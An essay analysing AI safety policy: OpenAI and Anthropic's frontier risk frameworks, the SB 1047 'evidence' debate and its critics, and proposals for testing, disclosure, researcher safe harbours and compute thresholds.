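OpenAI sometimes decides against its own commercial interest. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, it says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Models now have to pass a safety review before each new stage, from research to use by employees to public release. An internal advisory group may review these decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them, but no outside body has to agree to them.

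Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how much discretion a judge can have in deciding whether a threshold has been met. Anthropic's models meet the threshold if they could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The company also counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines doubling as two years' progress in one. In its example, developers normally multiply their effective computing power by 9 in a year, so doubled progress would multiply it by 81.

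*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes what happened as Anthropic approached that threshold. In its August risk report, the company put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, which saw the full version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's figures. In the policy's example, that means multiplying by 76 instead of 81, a difference too small to measure reliably. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

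On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models. The day before, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but called that judgement uncertain. The statements are compatible because the first is about the company's overall progress and the second is about a single model. Relying on expectations also makes sense, because by the time test scores show that progress has sped up, the research responsible is already finished.

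But outsiders can't check those expectations, because Anthropic removed its forecasts from what METR could publish. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details would show competitors how to go faster. That is a real danger, but the cuts leave the public with a conclusion and little of the evidence for it. The response is also unsettled. The policy lists plans for this point, such as keeping central records of all critical AI development and having AI search them for security threats, but according to Zinner, the filing says the company is still "evaluating the implications".

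The thresholds have also changed. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes to the thresholds for automated research and for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. Some revision is healthy, since the first definitions were partly guesses. The changes would be easier to trust if someone other than Anthropic had to approve each one.

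*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines promises people might have made in 2020, such as to pause if AI showed what looked like deception. It argues that models have now met or nearly met such triggers, so companies should pause. Nobody actually made those promises, and "what looked like deception" is so loose that an early chatbot's bluff might have qualified. The exercise still suggests that people grow used to a warning sign as they approach it, which is a good reason to write triggers down early and precisely.

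### The end of the pledge to pause

Before 2026, Anthropic's core commitment was not to train or deploy models without measures that kept the risks "below acceptable levels", as quoted in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*. The company dropped this unconditional promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. It now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own.

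Anthropic mainly argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It has promised to follow the industry measures where it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same. It adds that governments have moved slowly and that no single company can provide some safeguards alone, and it quotes RAND's view that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible".

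The critic Nathan Calvin listed the change among his complaints about Anthropic, which the blogger thezvi reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Calvin thinks the change abandons the company's promise to slow down or stop on its own when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, answered with a list of costly decisions the company had made for safety, including delaying a model. Calvin has the stronger argument on this point. A promise to stop matters most when stopping is expensive, and good conduct in other cases does not replace it. But Anthropic is right that a lone pause might achieve little, which is an argument for binding all developers at once.

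Anthropic has replaced part of its old commitment with public goals. One was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to break its rules, that would match the combined efforts of everyone in its public reward programme. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that Anthropic completed this on 6 October, almost three months early. The goals can evidently get work done, though Anthropic sets them and judges for itself whether it has met them.

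Both companies have also paused or delayed work without a binding promise to do so. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026. Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay.

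On 30 November 2026 the leaders of both companies called for common rules. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI proposed a series of capability thresholds for the whole industry. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before crossing each threshold. The first would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. This is the closest proposal so far to the blueprint, although a company wrote it and it covers only capabilities.

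OpenAI would measure capability using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model that gives the correct piece a 25 percent chance every time has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives it a 50 percent chance has a perplexity of 2, so lower is better. Perplexity is unlikely to reach its limit as quickly as scores on a set of exam questions, but it reveals little about any particular danger. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between companies and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning. It also reports that nobody outside OpenAI can verify its published values, because they are based on its own internal code. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

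Amodei gave a clearer answer on enforcement. He wants a law that requires companies to assess risks before they train a frontier model, with mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed outside organisations. As Mathur describes the plan, regulators could block a model's release, its use inside the company or even its training if they found the risks unacceptable. The developer would no longer have the final decision, but lawmakers or regulators would still have to decide which findings make a risk unacceptable.

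## Why safety advocates suspected a delaying tactic

In the autumn of 2024, some supporters of AI safety laws began to suspect that calls for evidence were a way to delay regulation. Transformer's article on if-then commitments described "a sudden uptick" in such calls from academics, executives and politicians, many of whom had criticised SB 1047 and doubted that AI might ever pose catastrophic risks. The article argued that anyone truly committed to evidence should offer concrete triggers for action, and that readers should ask whether those who refused merely wanted to forestall "any regulation at all".

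Bommasani and colleagues met about half of that standard. They proposed a blueprint made up of such triggers but named none. Their critics were also suspicious because of the timing of the statement, the history of the tobacco and oil industries, the vagueness of the milestones, and the authors' business interests.

### Timing and company

Zoe Lofgren of San Jose, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, wrote to Senator Wiener on 7 August 2024, almost seven weeks before the statement appeared. She saw "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties or create weapons, and urged the legislature to set the bill aside for further study (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Her source was Kapoor and colleagues' paper on marginal risk, which supports a narrower claim because it deals with open models and deliberate misuse, while SB 1047 also covered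 closed models and models that act with little human oversight.

Five days after the statement, Newsom wrote in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that any California-only approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Lofgren welcomed the veto the same day. Casado began *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024) by describing the relief the veto had brought to "advocates for common-sense AI regulation". He wanted new rules only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems", in a passage that Casper and colleagues quote.

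The vocabulary is much the same in all these texts, but the positions are not.

| | Date in 2024 | Catastrophic risk | New rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lofgren | 7 August | "Hypothetical", with little scientific evidence | Favoured action against "demonstrable" risks |
| Bommasani and colleagues | 24 September | Much riskier models likely soon | Wanted strong evidence before highly committal policy, and more transparency |
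| Newsom | 29 September | Real, and too serious to wait for a catastrophe | Wanted safety rules that did not depend only on a model's size and cost |
| Casado | 16 December | Still a matter of "research questions and hypotheticals" | Wanted none until people understood the marginal risks |

People who demand evidence disagree about which harms are real. Lofgren saw "ample evidence" of discrimination by AI. Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford centre on geopolitics and technology, said there had not been "massive evidence" of it. Casper and colleagues, who quote Helberg, call this coalition "diverse" and caution against a "one-dimensional view" of it.

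They are less careful about Newsom. They say he opposed the bill because nobody had yet observed the risks, which describes Lofgren's position better than his. Newsom explicitly disagreed with people who say "there's no problem here to solve". He objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, so it could give the public a false sense of security.

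The statement was probably timed deliberately, since its first paragraph mentions SB 1047, but people who want to influence a decision usually publish before it is made. On the same day as Lofgren's letter, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) told Newsom and legislative leaders in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* that they strongly supported the bill. The timing is no reason to doubt their sincerity or that of the seventeen academics.

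Six of the academics had also asked for strong evidence months earlier, in the March 2024 letter to NTIA. This does not fully clear them of suspicion, because Wiener had publicly outlined his bill in September 2023 and introduced the full text about a month before the letter. But the letter answered a federal agency's question about open models. Li and Stoica, the two signatories who had publicly opposed SB 1047, had no need to disguise their opposition in a neutral-sounding statement.

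### Whether the demand for evidence was consistent

A better test of sincerity is whether people who oppose a rule only because the harm is unproven will support rules against proven harms. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) told Lofgren that California was considering some 30 other AI bills, including ones on sexual deepfakes, election misinformation and discrimination, the harms she had accused him of neglecting. He added that a number of the technology companies opposing SB 1047 also opposed some or all of those bills.

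If Wiener was right, those companies fail the test, or at least had reasons for their opposition other than a lack of evidence. But a company may oppose a bill against a real harm because it thinks the bill is badly written, and Wiener did not name the companies. Newsom does better, because he signed more than a dozen bills on what he called "specific, known risks" in the 30 days before the veto. The academics' record is mixed. The letter to NTIA accepted that there was good evidence about child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, but the 2024 statement does not endorse a law against either.

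More evidence of danger would not have satisfied every opponent. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) objected that the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. This is an objection of principle, so studies of how dangerous models are could not settle it. When people who hold this objection also ask for more research, supporters of regulation have reason to wonder whether any findings would change those people's minds.

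Wiener disputed that evidence was lacking. He cited press reports that national security experts had found AI models fast approaching a dangerous level of skill with biological weapons. One expert who had tested a model intensively said that such tools had been useless a year earlier and were now "quite good". He also pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves identified help with weapons as a potential threat from their models. This evidence was weaker than a controlled trial would provide, but there was more of it than Lofgren suggested in her letter.

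Lofgren also objected that the bill relied on testing standards that did not yet exist, so developers could not know whether they had complied. Wiener answered that a detailed federal draft was available, and that lawmakers who insist on waiting until standards are completely clear will "never enact any legislation at all". Vague standards are a real problem for a company facing large penalties, but developers have little reason to agree on precise ones while no law requires any.

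*Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by Senator Scott Wiener's office, collected supporters' reactions to the veto. Wiener called any suggestion that the bill had no empirical basis "patently absurd". Nathan Calvin, then at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, called the veto a "dangerous gamble" because catastrophic threats might develop quickly. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, another sponsor, blamed the influence of the "deep pocketed tech industry". None of them mentioned the seventeen academics.

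### Tobacco and fossil fuels

Casper and colleagues compare some calls for evidence to what they call the "Deny and Delay Playbook". They draw mainly on *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway's history of the disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. In each dispute, industries promoted biased science to cast doubt on the risk and argued publicly that there was not yet enough evidence to act.

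To show how similar the arguments sound, Casper and colleagues print three quotations with the identifying words removed and invite readers to guess who said what. The first is from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, a year after the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. He wanted no action "unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". The second is from the physicist Fred Singer, who in 1990 called the science of climate change "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". The third is from a 2024 letter to Newsom by Lofgren and other members of Congress.

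The similarity between the quotations is weak evidence of a common strategy. Lofgren used nearly the same words about open models in her letter to Wiener. Her next sentence cited NTIA's report, which had just advised the government to monitor such models without restricting them. Quoted without that subject and source, her specific claim looks like a general denial. A scientist who believes the evidence is thin will also say much the same as a lobbyist who is paid to call it thin, so one has to find out what each of them knew to tell them apart.

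S. J. Green was head of research at British American Tobacco in the 1960s and 1970s, when, according to Hiscott's *Smokescreen* (2025), the company was concealing evidence of the dangers of smoking. Green helped run its campaign of denial but later broke with it, and he came to regard a demand for scientific proof as "a formula for inaction and delay". The 2025 *Science* paper reports that fossil fuel companies misled the public about climate change although their internal reports anticipated severe harm. It cites a 1980 publication by the American Petroleum Institute.

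For the tobacco analogy to hold in full, AI companies would have to know that their products are seriously dangerous, hide the evidence, and then demand that others produce it. In 2024 much of the public record suggested otherwise. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had warned a Senate committee about the weapons risk in July 2023, whereas tobacco executives did not go to Congress to warn that cigarettes might kill people. OpenAI had also discussed the risk in its published description of GPT-4 that March.

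Hiscott, whose essay in the online magazine AI Frontiers does not mention the 2024 statement, concedes this difference. Her cynical explanation is that by stressing the danger, industry leaders present themselves as the only people able to manage it and so gain influence over their own regulation. This may be true of some of them. But if a company's silence and its warnings both count as signs of self-interest, nothing it does could count against the theory.

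There were some signs of concealment too. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had filed a complaint accusing OpenAI of illegally barring employees from airing safety risks. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), in a letter to the speaker of the State Assembly, cited the report as a reason to support SB 1047's protection for whistleblowers. Hiscott adds a report that Meta had entered a specially tuned version of a model in a public ranking and released a different one. The complaint is more relevant than the ranking, because a company that exaggerates a model's quality is not necessarily hiding a danger. But neither report shows that a company knew of a catastrophic risk and kept it secret. To extend the analogy to the seventeen academics, a critic would have to show that they knew about it as well, and nobody has published evidence that they did.

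A weaker version of the analogy does not depend on secrets. Honest doubt can delay a rule as effectively as dishonest doubt, and an industry that profits from delay has good reason to promote honest doubters. This version is much easier to defend, but it concerns consequences and does not imply that anyone acted in bad faith.

The ozone layer may be a more useful precedent than tobacco. Casper and colleagues quote Oreskes and Conway's account of how scientists predicted damage to the ozone layer before anyone had detected any, and how that prediction led people to look for it. Those scientists could not have met a demand for proof of damage at the start, but they had a theory that others could test. Good research on AI catastrophes would need to provide one too.

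"Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy", a later paper in Science by the academics who wrote the 2024 statement, accepts much of the historical argument. It says that evidence-based policy has "at times been co-opted to justify inaction", gives tobacco and fossil fuels as examples, and cites Casper and colleagues' critique. It does not discuss whether the 2024 statement could be used in the same way.

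### Milestones without a finishing line

A vague research programme helps anyone who wants to delay, because nobody can show that it is complete. Casper and colleagues call the statement's four milestones "extremely easy to agree with" but "unworkably vague", since it is unclear what reaching any of them would mean.

Casper and colleagues add that some of the milestones were arguably complete already. The first was a classification of risks, and the AI Risk Repository, a database that sorts the AI risks discussed in the literature, predates the statement. If it does not count, they cannot see what would. The second was research on marginal risk, and studies of particular fields already existed. In their view, the third and fourth, classifying possible policies and matching them to circumstances, are simply the first two stages of making regulation, which several governments were already working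 on.

Bommasani and colleagues did not say what evidence would be enough to justify a strong law, whereas researchers in a drug trial normally say beforehand which result will count as success. Without such a rule, a lawmaker cannot tell whether the evidence on, say, biological weapons is now good enough. An opponent of any bill can say that the research is unfinished, and a supporter can say just as fairly that it was finished in 2024.

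However, the authors presented the milestones as goals for their meetings and never wrote that lawmakers must wait for them. Casper and colleagues worry that "similar arguments could be misused" to obstruct policy, but they do not say that the authors are obstructing it.

The vagueness also has an innocent explanation. The group included Narayanan, who thinks governments should not act on estimates of the probability of extinction, and Song, who had just helped write a paper about extreme risks. Seventeen people with views that far apart probably could not have agreed on a specific trigger. But people who wanted no new rules at all could also accept a text general enough for all seventeen to sign.

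The same problem affects the parts of the statement that safety advocates liked. As Casper and colleagues note, the statement proposed a registry, testing, incident reports and monitoring but gave regulators no particular role in them. The Science paper, published ten months later, is more definite and recommends that governments "require major AI companies to disclose more information about their safety practices".

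### The authors' business interests

Casper and colleagues make their most serious charge about disclosure. They found that five of the seventeen authors had ties to for-profit companies which the statement did not disclose:

- Joelle Pineau was vice president of AI research at Meta;
- Fei-Fei Li had co-founded World Labs;
- Percy Liang had co-founded Together AI;
- Ion Stoica had co-founded Databricks and Anyscale;
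- Gaël Varoquaux had co-founded :probabl.

The statement listed only their universities and research institutes. In October 2024 the authors added a disclaimer, which Casper and colleagues quote. In it they acknowledged that several authors had "unlisted affiliations", without naming the authors or the companies, and said that the text reflected their personal views and not those of any organisation.

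The critics are clearly right about disclosure. Readers need to know that one author is a Meta vice president to judge whether that author has an interest in AI policy. The added disclaimer indicated that there were ties to look for but did not list them. Casper and colleagues go further by calling the ties "conveniently hidden", which suggests they were hidden on purpose.

Some of the ties were easy to find. That May, Goldman (2024) had relayed a report in Fortune about Li's new company, World Labs, and named Andreessen Horowitz among its investors. The firm employs Casado, one of SB 1047's most active opponents. Fortune's *Fei-Fei Li* puts the company's initial funding at $230 million, with Andreessen Horowitz as one of three lead investors. In Li, Casado and Torenberg's *Fei-Fei Li* (2025), a podcast from the firm, the hosts introduce Casado as an early investor in World Labs.

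The tie is a good reason to examine Li's arguments closely, but it does not show that her investors influenced them. Training a new model expensive enough to fall under SB 1047 would have used over 40 percent of World Labs' initial funding. Meta had much more at stake because it was training very large models and releasing them openly.

The Science paper lists its authors' interests by name. Seven of the original seventeen report a tie to a for-profit company there. Li, Liang and Stoica are among them, and the other four were not on Casper and colleagues' list:

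- Sanjeev Arora worked part-time at Meta;
- Yejin Choi was a consultant to the chip maker Nvidia;
- Sanmi Koyejo had co-founded Virtue AI;
- Dawn Song had founded Oasis Labs and was also at Virtue AI.

The two lists together contain nine of the seventeen authors, but not Bommasani, the lead author. Some of the ties may have begun after September 2024, so the count of nine does not prove that Casper and colleagues undercounted. The Science paper reports no ties for Pineau or Varoquaux, and readers cannot tell from it whether theirs had ended.

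Supporters of SB 1047 also had outside connections. Fortune (2024) reported in July that Dan Hendrycks, a prominent supporter of the bill, advised Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. The nonprofit he led, the Center for AI Safety, received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with ties to the effective altruism movement, which is concerned about existential risk. A foundation grant differs from owning shares in a company that a law might affect. But a backer's interests don't refute an argument, and rejecting arguments on that basis would rule out most of the debate over SB 1047 on both sides.

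### Industry money in AI research

Ties like these are common in the field. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the top 20 organisations by number of papers accepted at the NeurIPS conference in 2023, according to Casper and colleagues. Hiscott cites a 2020 study of a handful of prestigious universities, which found that 88 percent of AI faculty had at some point worked for large technology companies or received money from them. Among researchers in ethics, the figure was 97 percent. These figures cover whole careers and include research grants, so they are not comparable with the current positions that Casper and colleagues counted, but they suggest that the seventeen authors were not unusual.

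This is a bigger problem for the central rule than for the authors' reputations, because if strong regulation needs strong evidence, it matters who produces that evidence. Hiscott reports that research on other industries has found a strong correlation between company funding and conclusions that suit the company. She also cites a 2024 paper which found that AI publications written entirely by industry authors are about 73 percent more likely to be highly cited than those written entirely by academics. This doesn't prove bias, since the reason may be that companies have more computing power and do work that others need. But it does give companies a large say in which questions the field considers important.

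Companies can create this bias without publishing false results, by leaving some subjects unstudied. Hiscott notes that in the 2022 study of 100 influential AI papers, only 2 percent mentioned any possible negative effect of the technology. A lawmaker who counted papers would conclude that AI has many benefits and few risks, even if every paper was accurate.

### Motive

The public record does not show that the seventeen authors shared an intention to delay regulation, and much of their statement fits poorly with that aim. They wrote that much riskier models were likely in the near future and asked for an early warning system, which people who wanted lawmakers to relax would be unlikely to do. A transparency requirement or a registry would also have created new duties for the companies some of them worked with.

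Song's other work suggests the same. She co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in Science in 2024, with Bengio, Hinton and David Krueger. Krueger later wrote the critique with Casper and a third colleague. They thank both Song and Bommasani for discussions, so the two camps were evidently talking to each other.

A sceptic can reply that most of the statement's requests would do the industry little harm. Companies lose little from public research grants or a series of meetings, and on transparency the authors mostly asked for further study. Some of the seventeen may also have signed because they hoped for a veto. Li and Stoica, at least, may have welcomed anything that made one more likely.

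Bommasani's later remarks suggest that he was sincerely unsure about regulation rather than speaking for the industry. In a 2025 interview, Stanford HAI's *Fostering Effective Policy for a Brave New AI World*, he called most ideas for AI policy "highly speculative" and said that changing business incentives might sometimes work better than regulating. He also said that he had "no idea if we're making language models safer", and wanted legal protection for outsiders who test models in good faith.

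### Effect

There is better evidence that opponents of regulation used these academics' work before the statement existed. Kapoor and colleagues published their paper on marginal risk in February 2024, and Lofgren cited it in her August letter opposing SB 1047. Two days later, CalChamber (2024), the news service of the California Chamber of Commerce, reported both the letter and Li's warning that the bill would be a "death knell" for academic AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* cites Lofgren's letter in a footnote. Within six months, an unresolved research question had become an argument against a bill, losing some of its original qualifications at each step.

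Lofgren and Eshoo also cited a paper that Koyejo had co-written, on whether language models really acquire new abilities suddenly, to show how unsettled the field was. They concluded that there was a "lack of evidentiary basis" for such a restrictive law, but they supported the bill's whistleblower protections and public reporting requirements. Objecting to some measures for lack of evidence while supporting others is roughly how the central rule ought to work.

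Bommasani claims a larger effect at the federal level. In the Stanford HAI interview, he said that the work on marginal risk informed NTIA's final report and shaped the American approach to open models, and that this approach had continued under President Trump. Whether leaving open models unrestricted is harmful delay or sensible restraint depends on how dangerous those models turn out to be.

There is much less evidence that the 2024 statement changed anything. Newsom did not mention it in his veto message. Like its authors, he disliked thresholds based on computing power, but for a different reason. He had learned weeks before that Li, whom the California Chamber quoted at length, and eight members of Congress from his own party were opposed.

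After the veto, investors continued to use the language of evidence. Fortune (2024) put Casado and Song on stage together that December. Casado admitted that he had "a bias" as a venture capitalist, but said he had been "driving the conversation" about SB 1047 and hoped that academics and technologists would inform policymakers in future. His essay appeared the same month. On an undated podcast page, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) argues for "evidence-based, technology-neutral policy" as part of its campaign for a federal AI law, and again refers to marginal risk.

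Casado's version of the rule is much stricter than the academics', since it would hold back any new regulation. The academics are not responsible for what an investor did with their idea, but they could have made it harder for him by explicitly exempting testing and transparency laws.

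## Rules that produce evidence

The 2024 statement contains no exemption for testing and transparency laws, and its critics proposed one. Casper and colleagues accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive regulation. But they argue that not knowing how dangerous a model is gives lawmakers more reason to adopt process regulation, which requires the developer to test the model, keep records and report problems. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, while a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is process regulation.

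Casper and colleagues wrote this in February 2025, and by July all seventeen academics had come to a similar position. They write in their Science paper that policymakers facing the evidence dilemma "should not remain idle" and should use policy to produce evidence faster.

The two kinds of regulation overlap more than the food example suggests. Requiring developers to test a model for three months before release is process regulation, but it also keeps the model off the market for those months. Similarly, an auditor who can only publish a report informs people, but giving the auditor power to order changes also restricts the developer. A lawmaker applying the central rule should therefore consider how burdensome a measure is and how easily a later legislature can undo it, regardless of its label.

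### Fifteen goals

Casper and colleagues list fifteen goals for lawmakers, none of which depends on which AI risk turns out to be real. They fall into four groups:

- Institutions: governments would set up institutes to research risks, evaluate systems and recommend good practice.
- Documentation: developers would register their most advanced models, even ones they do not plan to release, and describe each model's size and intended use. They would assess the risks, have an independent party do the same, and explain how they plan to reduce them. They would also report on how people use a model after release, on security, on computing power and on any procedure for shutting a model down.
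- Accountability: the authorities would receive all of these documents and the public would get redacted copies. Courts could compare a defendant's documents with those of rival companies.
- Detection: developers would label AI-generated content and report serious incidents promptly, and the law would protect and reward whistleblowers.

The documents are meant to change behaviour as well as inform people. Fear of lawsuits now discourages companies from writing dangers down, and Casper and colleagues cite Grimshaw v. Ford (1981) as a precedent. If the law requires a written record, companies can no longer protect themselves by staying silent, and they have a strong reason to fix a recorded danger before it comes up in court. This works only if the law specifies what the record must contain. Otherwise lawyers can comply with a document that mentions every danger in general terms without admitting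 any specific one.

Companies may object that fifteen duties are too many. Casper and colleagues answer that paperwork costs far less than limits on what a company may sell, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to carry out the most expensive duties, such as risk assessments. This answer is convincing for those three companies, which can drop their voluntary promises at any time, but less so for a smaller developer or a company that must satisfy several governments at once. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with foreign rules and voluntary frameworks up to June 2026, finds that countries and US states still disagree about key definitions and whom the rules should cover.

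Another objection is that reporting duties gradually lead to heavier rules and lawsuits. Casper and colleagues concede that this happens and can hurt companies. But they point out that heavier rules would follow only if the new information persuaded lawmakers to pass them, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. This reply is convincing about legislation but weaker about lawsuits, since a jury may punish a company for a danger that its engineers recorded and reasonably judged to be small.

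Casper and colleagues also checked seven jurisdictions against their list in February 2025. Counting partial measures and proposals, the European Union had 14 of the 15 items, China 10, South Korea 8, the United States 3 and the United Kingdom 1. None of the jurisdictions let courts compare developers' documents, which SB 1047 would have done in California. The count gives weak and strong rules equal weight, and it is out of date for the United States, where California now has laws on risk assessment, safety plans, incident reports and whistleblowers.

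### What the academics changed

The Science paper covers much of the same ground as the 2024 statement, but addresses more of it to legislators.

| Subject | September 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Researchers should develop and run tests | Policymakers should give developers incentives to test and to involve outsiders |
| Disclosure | Requirements would help, but their content needs study | Policymakers should require major companies to disclose safety practices, especially to the public |
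| Harm after release | Build a warning system; the recipient of warnings is undecided | Policymakers should increase monitoring; who reports what to whom is still undecided |
| Outside researchers | No legal protection proposed | The law should shield good-faith research |
| Society's defences | Develop new ones | Strengthen them now, since many are weak even without AI |
| Compute thresholds | No solid evidence for the numbers | Plan for updates and do not rely on compute alone |
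| Highly committal policy | Needs a high evidentiary standard | Not discussed |

The biggest change is that the Science paper omits the rule that highly committal policy needs strong evidence, which caused most of the argument in 2024. The academics do not retract the rule, and they may still believe it. But a politician citing them against a transparency law would now have to ignore their explicit recommendation to pass one. The paper keeps the emphasis on marginal risk and the call for long-term research into safer AI.

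Tests before release can reveal a dangerous ability while the developer can still withhold the model. The authors want developers and outside testers to publish the conditions of each test: how long the testers had, how much access they got, whether the developer paid them, whether they were free to report bad results, and how the results affected the decision to release. These details matter because a reassuring result from a rushed test is weak evidence, and the authors cite press reports that competition was shortening developers' own tests. However, they recommend only incentives for testing, without specifying them.

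The authors are firmer about disclosure. A published safety framework shows what a developer has promised to do about a risk, and published test results show how large the developer believes the risk is. Under most existing laws, this information goes to governments. They want the public to have much of it too, because journalists, academics and ordinary citizens are often the first to identify harm.

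Companies were disclosing little at the time. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index graded 14 major developers on how much they told the public, using reports the developers submitted. In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues give average scores of 47 percent for risks, 31 percent for measures against those risks, 32 percent for the sources of training data, and 15 percent for effects after release. Bommasani and Liang helped produce the index, so it is not independent support for their views. The index measures openness, not safety, and the 2024 scores predate the American laws discussed below.

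The 15 percent score is the main reason for the recommendation on monitoring. Once a model is in use, only its developer and the companies that distribute it can see what most people do with it. Anthropic has published figures showing that its users mostly wanted help with software and technical writing. Reports of harm would also show what went wrong and who was harmed. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) already collects AI incidents from news stories, but its collection leaves out incidents that journalists don't cover.

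The Science paper offers the US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 as a model for incident reporting. This is an unfortunate choice because, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out, nobody had settled which incidents companies must report four years after Congress passed the law. The Science paper has the same gap, since it acknowledges that AI has no precise standards for what counts as an adverse event.

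### Protecting outside researchers

Legal protection for outside researchers would produce evidence that companies cannot or will not produce themselves. To test whether a model will help with a crime, a researcher usually has to bypass its safeguards, and most developers' terms of service forbid that. A researcher who reports a flaw may lose the account needed to study it, or face a lawsuit.

Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief whose six authors include Bommasani and Liang, summarises a review of seven leading developers, none of which offered comprehensive protection for outside research. Many prominent companies had promised at the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems, but more than a year later they had kept that promise unevenly. Some paid for reports of security flaws, but few strongly encouraged safety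 research.

The brief proposes a safe harbour, a guarantee that a company will not ban or sue people who test its systems in good faith. More than 350 researchers and advocates had asked for one in an open letter in March 2024. Software security researchers have had similar protections for years, including legal safeguards from the US Department of Justice. The Science paper proposes putting the guarantee into law for researchers who follow set rules of conduct and disclose flaws responsibly.

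A criminal could claim to be a researcher, so the rules of conduct would have to specify which systems people may test and how much warning a developer gets before a flaw becomes public. Other companies may also need the warning, because a trick that defeats one language model's safeguards often works on others, as Bommasani and colleagues note in the California report.

The Science paper's remaining measure is to strengthen society's defences. This would produce little evidence, but it is easy to justify without evidence because it also reduces risks that existed before AI. For example, suppliers of biological materials could screen their customers, and companies could improve cybersecurity that experts already consider inadequate.

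### Who has to report

Any reporting law needs a test for who must comply, and most AI laws use training compute. The thresholds that Bommasani and colleagues criticised in 2024 still look arbitrary, because California and the EU set different ones and at most one of the two can mark the point at which models become dangerous. Davis Polk's *California Governor Signs Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* points out that the threshold California adopted in 2025, 10^26 operations, is ten times the EU's.

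Casper and colleagues defend such thresholds as a way to decide who has to register. If a threshold determined whether a developer could release a model, they would want a careful comparison of costs and benefits and regular revision. But a mistake about who has to register means that some company does unnecessary paperwork, a risk they call "practically negligible". They are right about companies that a threshold covers by mistake, but a threshold can also miss a dangerous model trained with less compute, and then the government learns nothing about it.

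In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues take a more practical view of compute than they did in the statement. They compare four kinds of threshold:

| Basis | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Number of employees | Can spare small firms | Small firms can build powerful models |
| Cost | Training compute | Developers can estimate it before training | Weak guide to risk |
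| Model | Score on a test of hacking | Directly related to misuse | People disagree about which tests to trust |
| Impact | Number of users | Directly related to widespread harm | Known only after release |

Developers can estimate compute before they train a model, which is a strong argument for using it to decide which models the rules cover. If the test were a million users instead, a developer would learn too late that it had to follow rules on training data. Outsiders may also be able to check compute with help from the companies that run data centres. That matters because an earlier AI rule in New York let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them, and many apparently decided it did not.

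Better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of ability. If that amount halved every year, a model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations today could be matched in three years by one that takes 2.5 × 10^25, far below California's threshold of 10^26. Meanwhile, cheaper computing power pushes more models over the threshold. Crowell & Moring's *California’s Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers* quotes a projection of about 30 models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A fixed threshold would therefore cover many ordinary models while missing some efficient new ones. Bommasani and colleagues recommend using compute only as a simple first filter, and making it possible to replace the measure itself as well as the threshold.

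### The California report and SB 53

Bommasani and colleagues published the California report on 17 June 2025 and took no position on any bill. They recommend public disclosure of how developers obtain training data, manage risks, protect their models from theft and test them before release, and of how people use the models afterwards.

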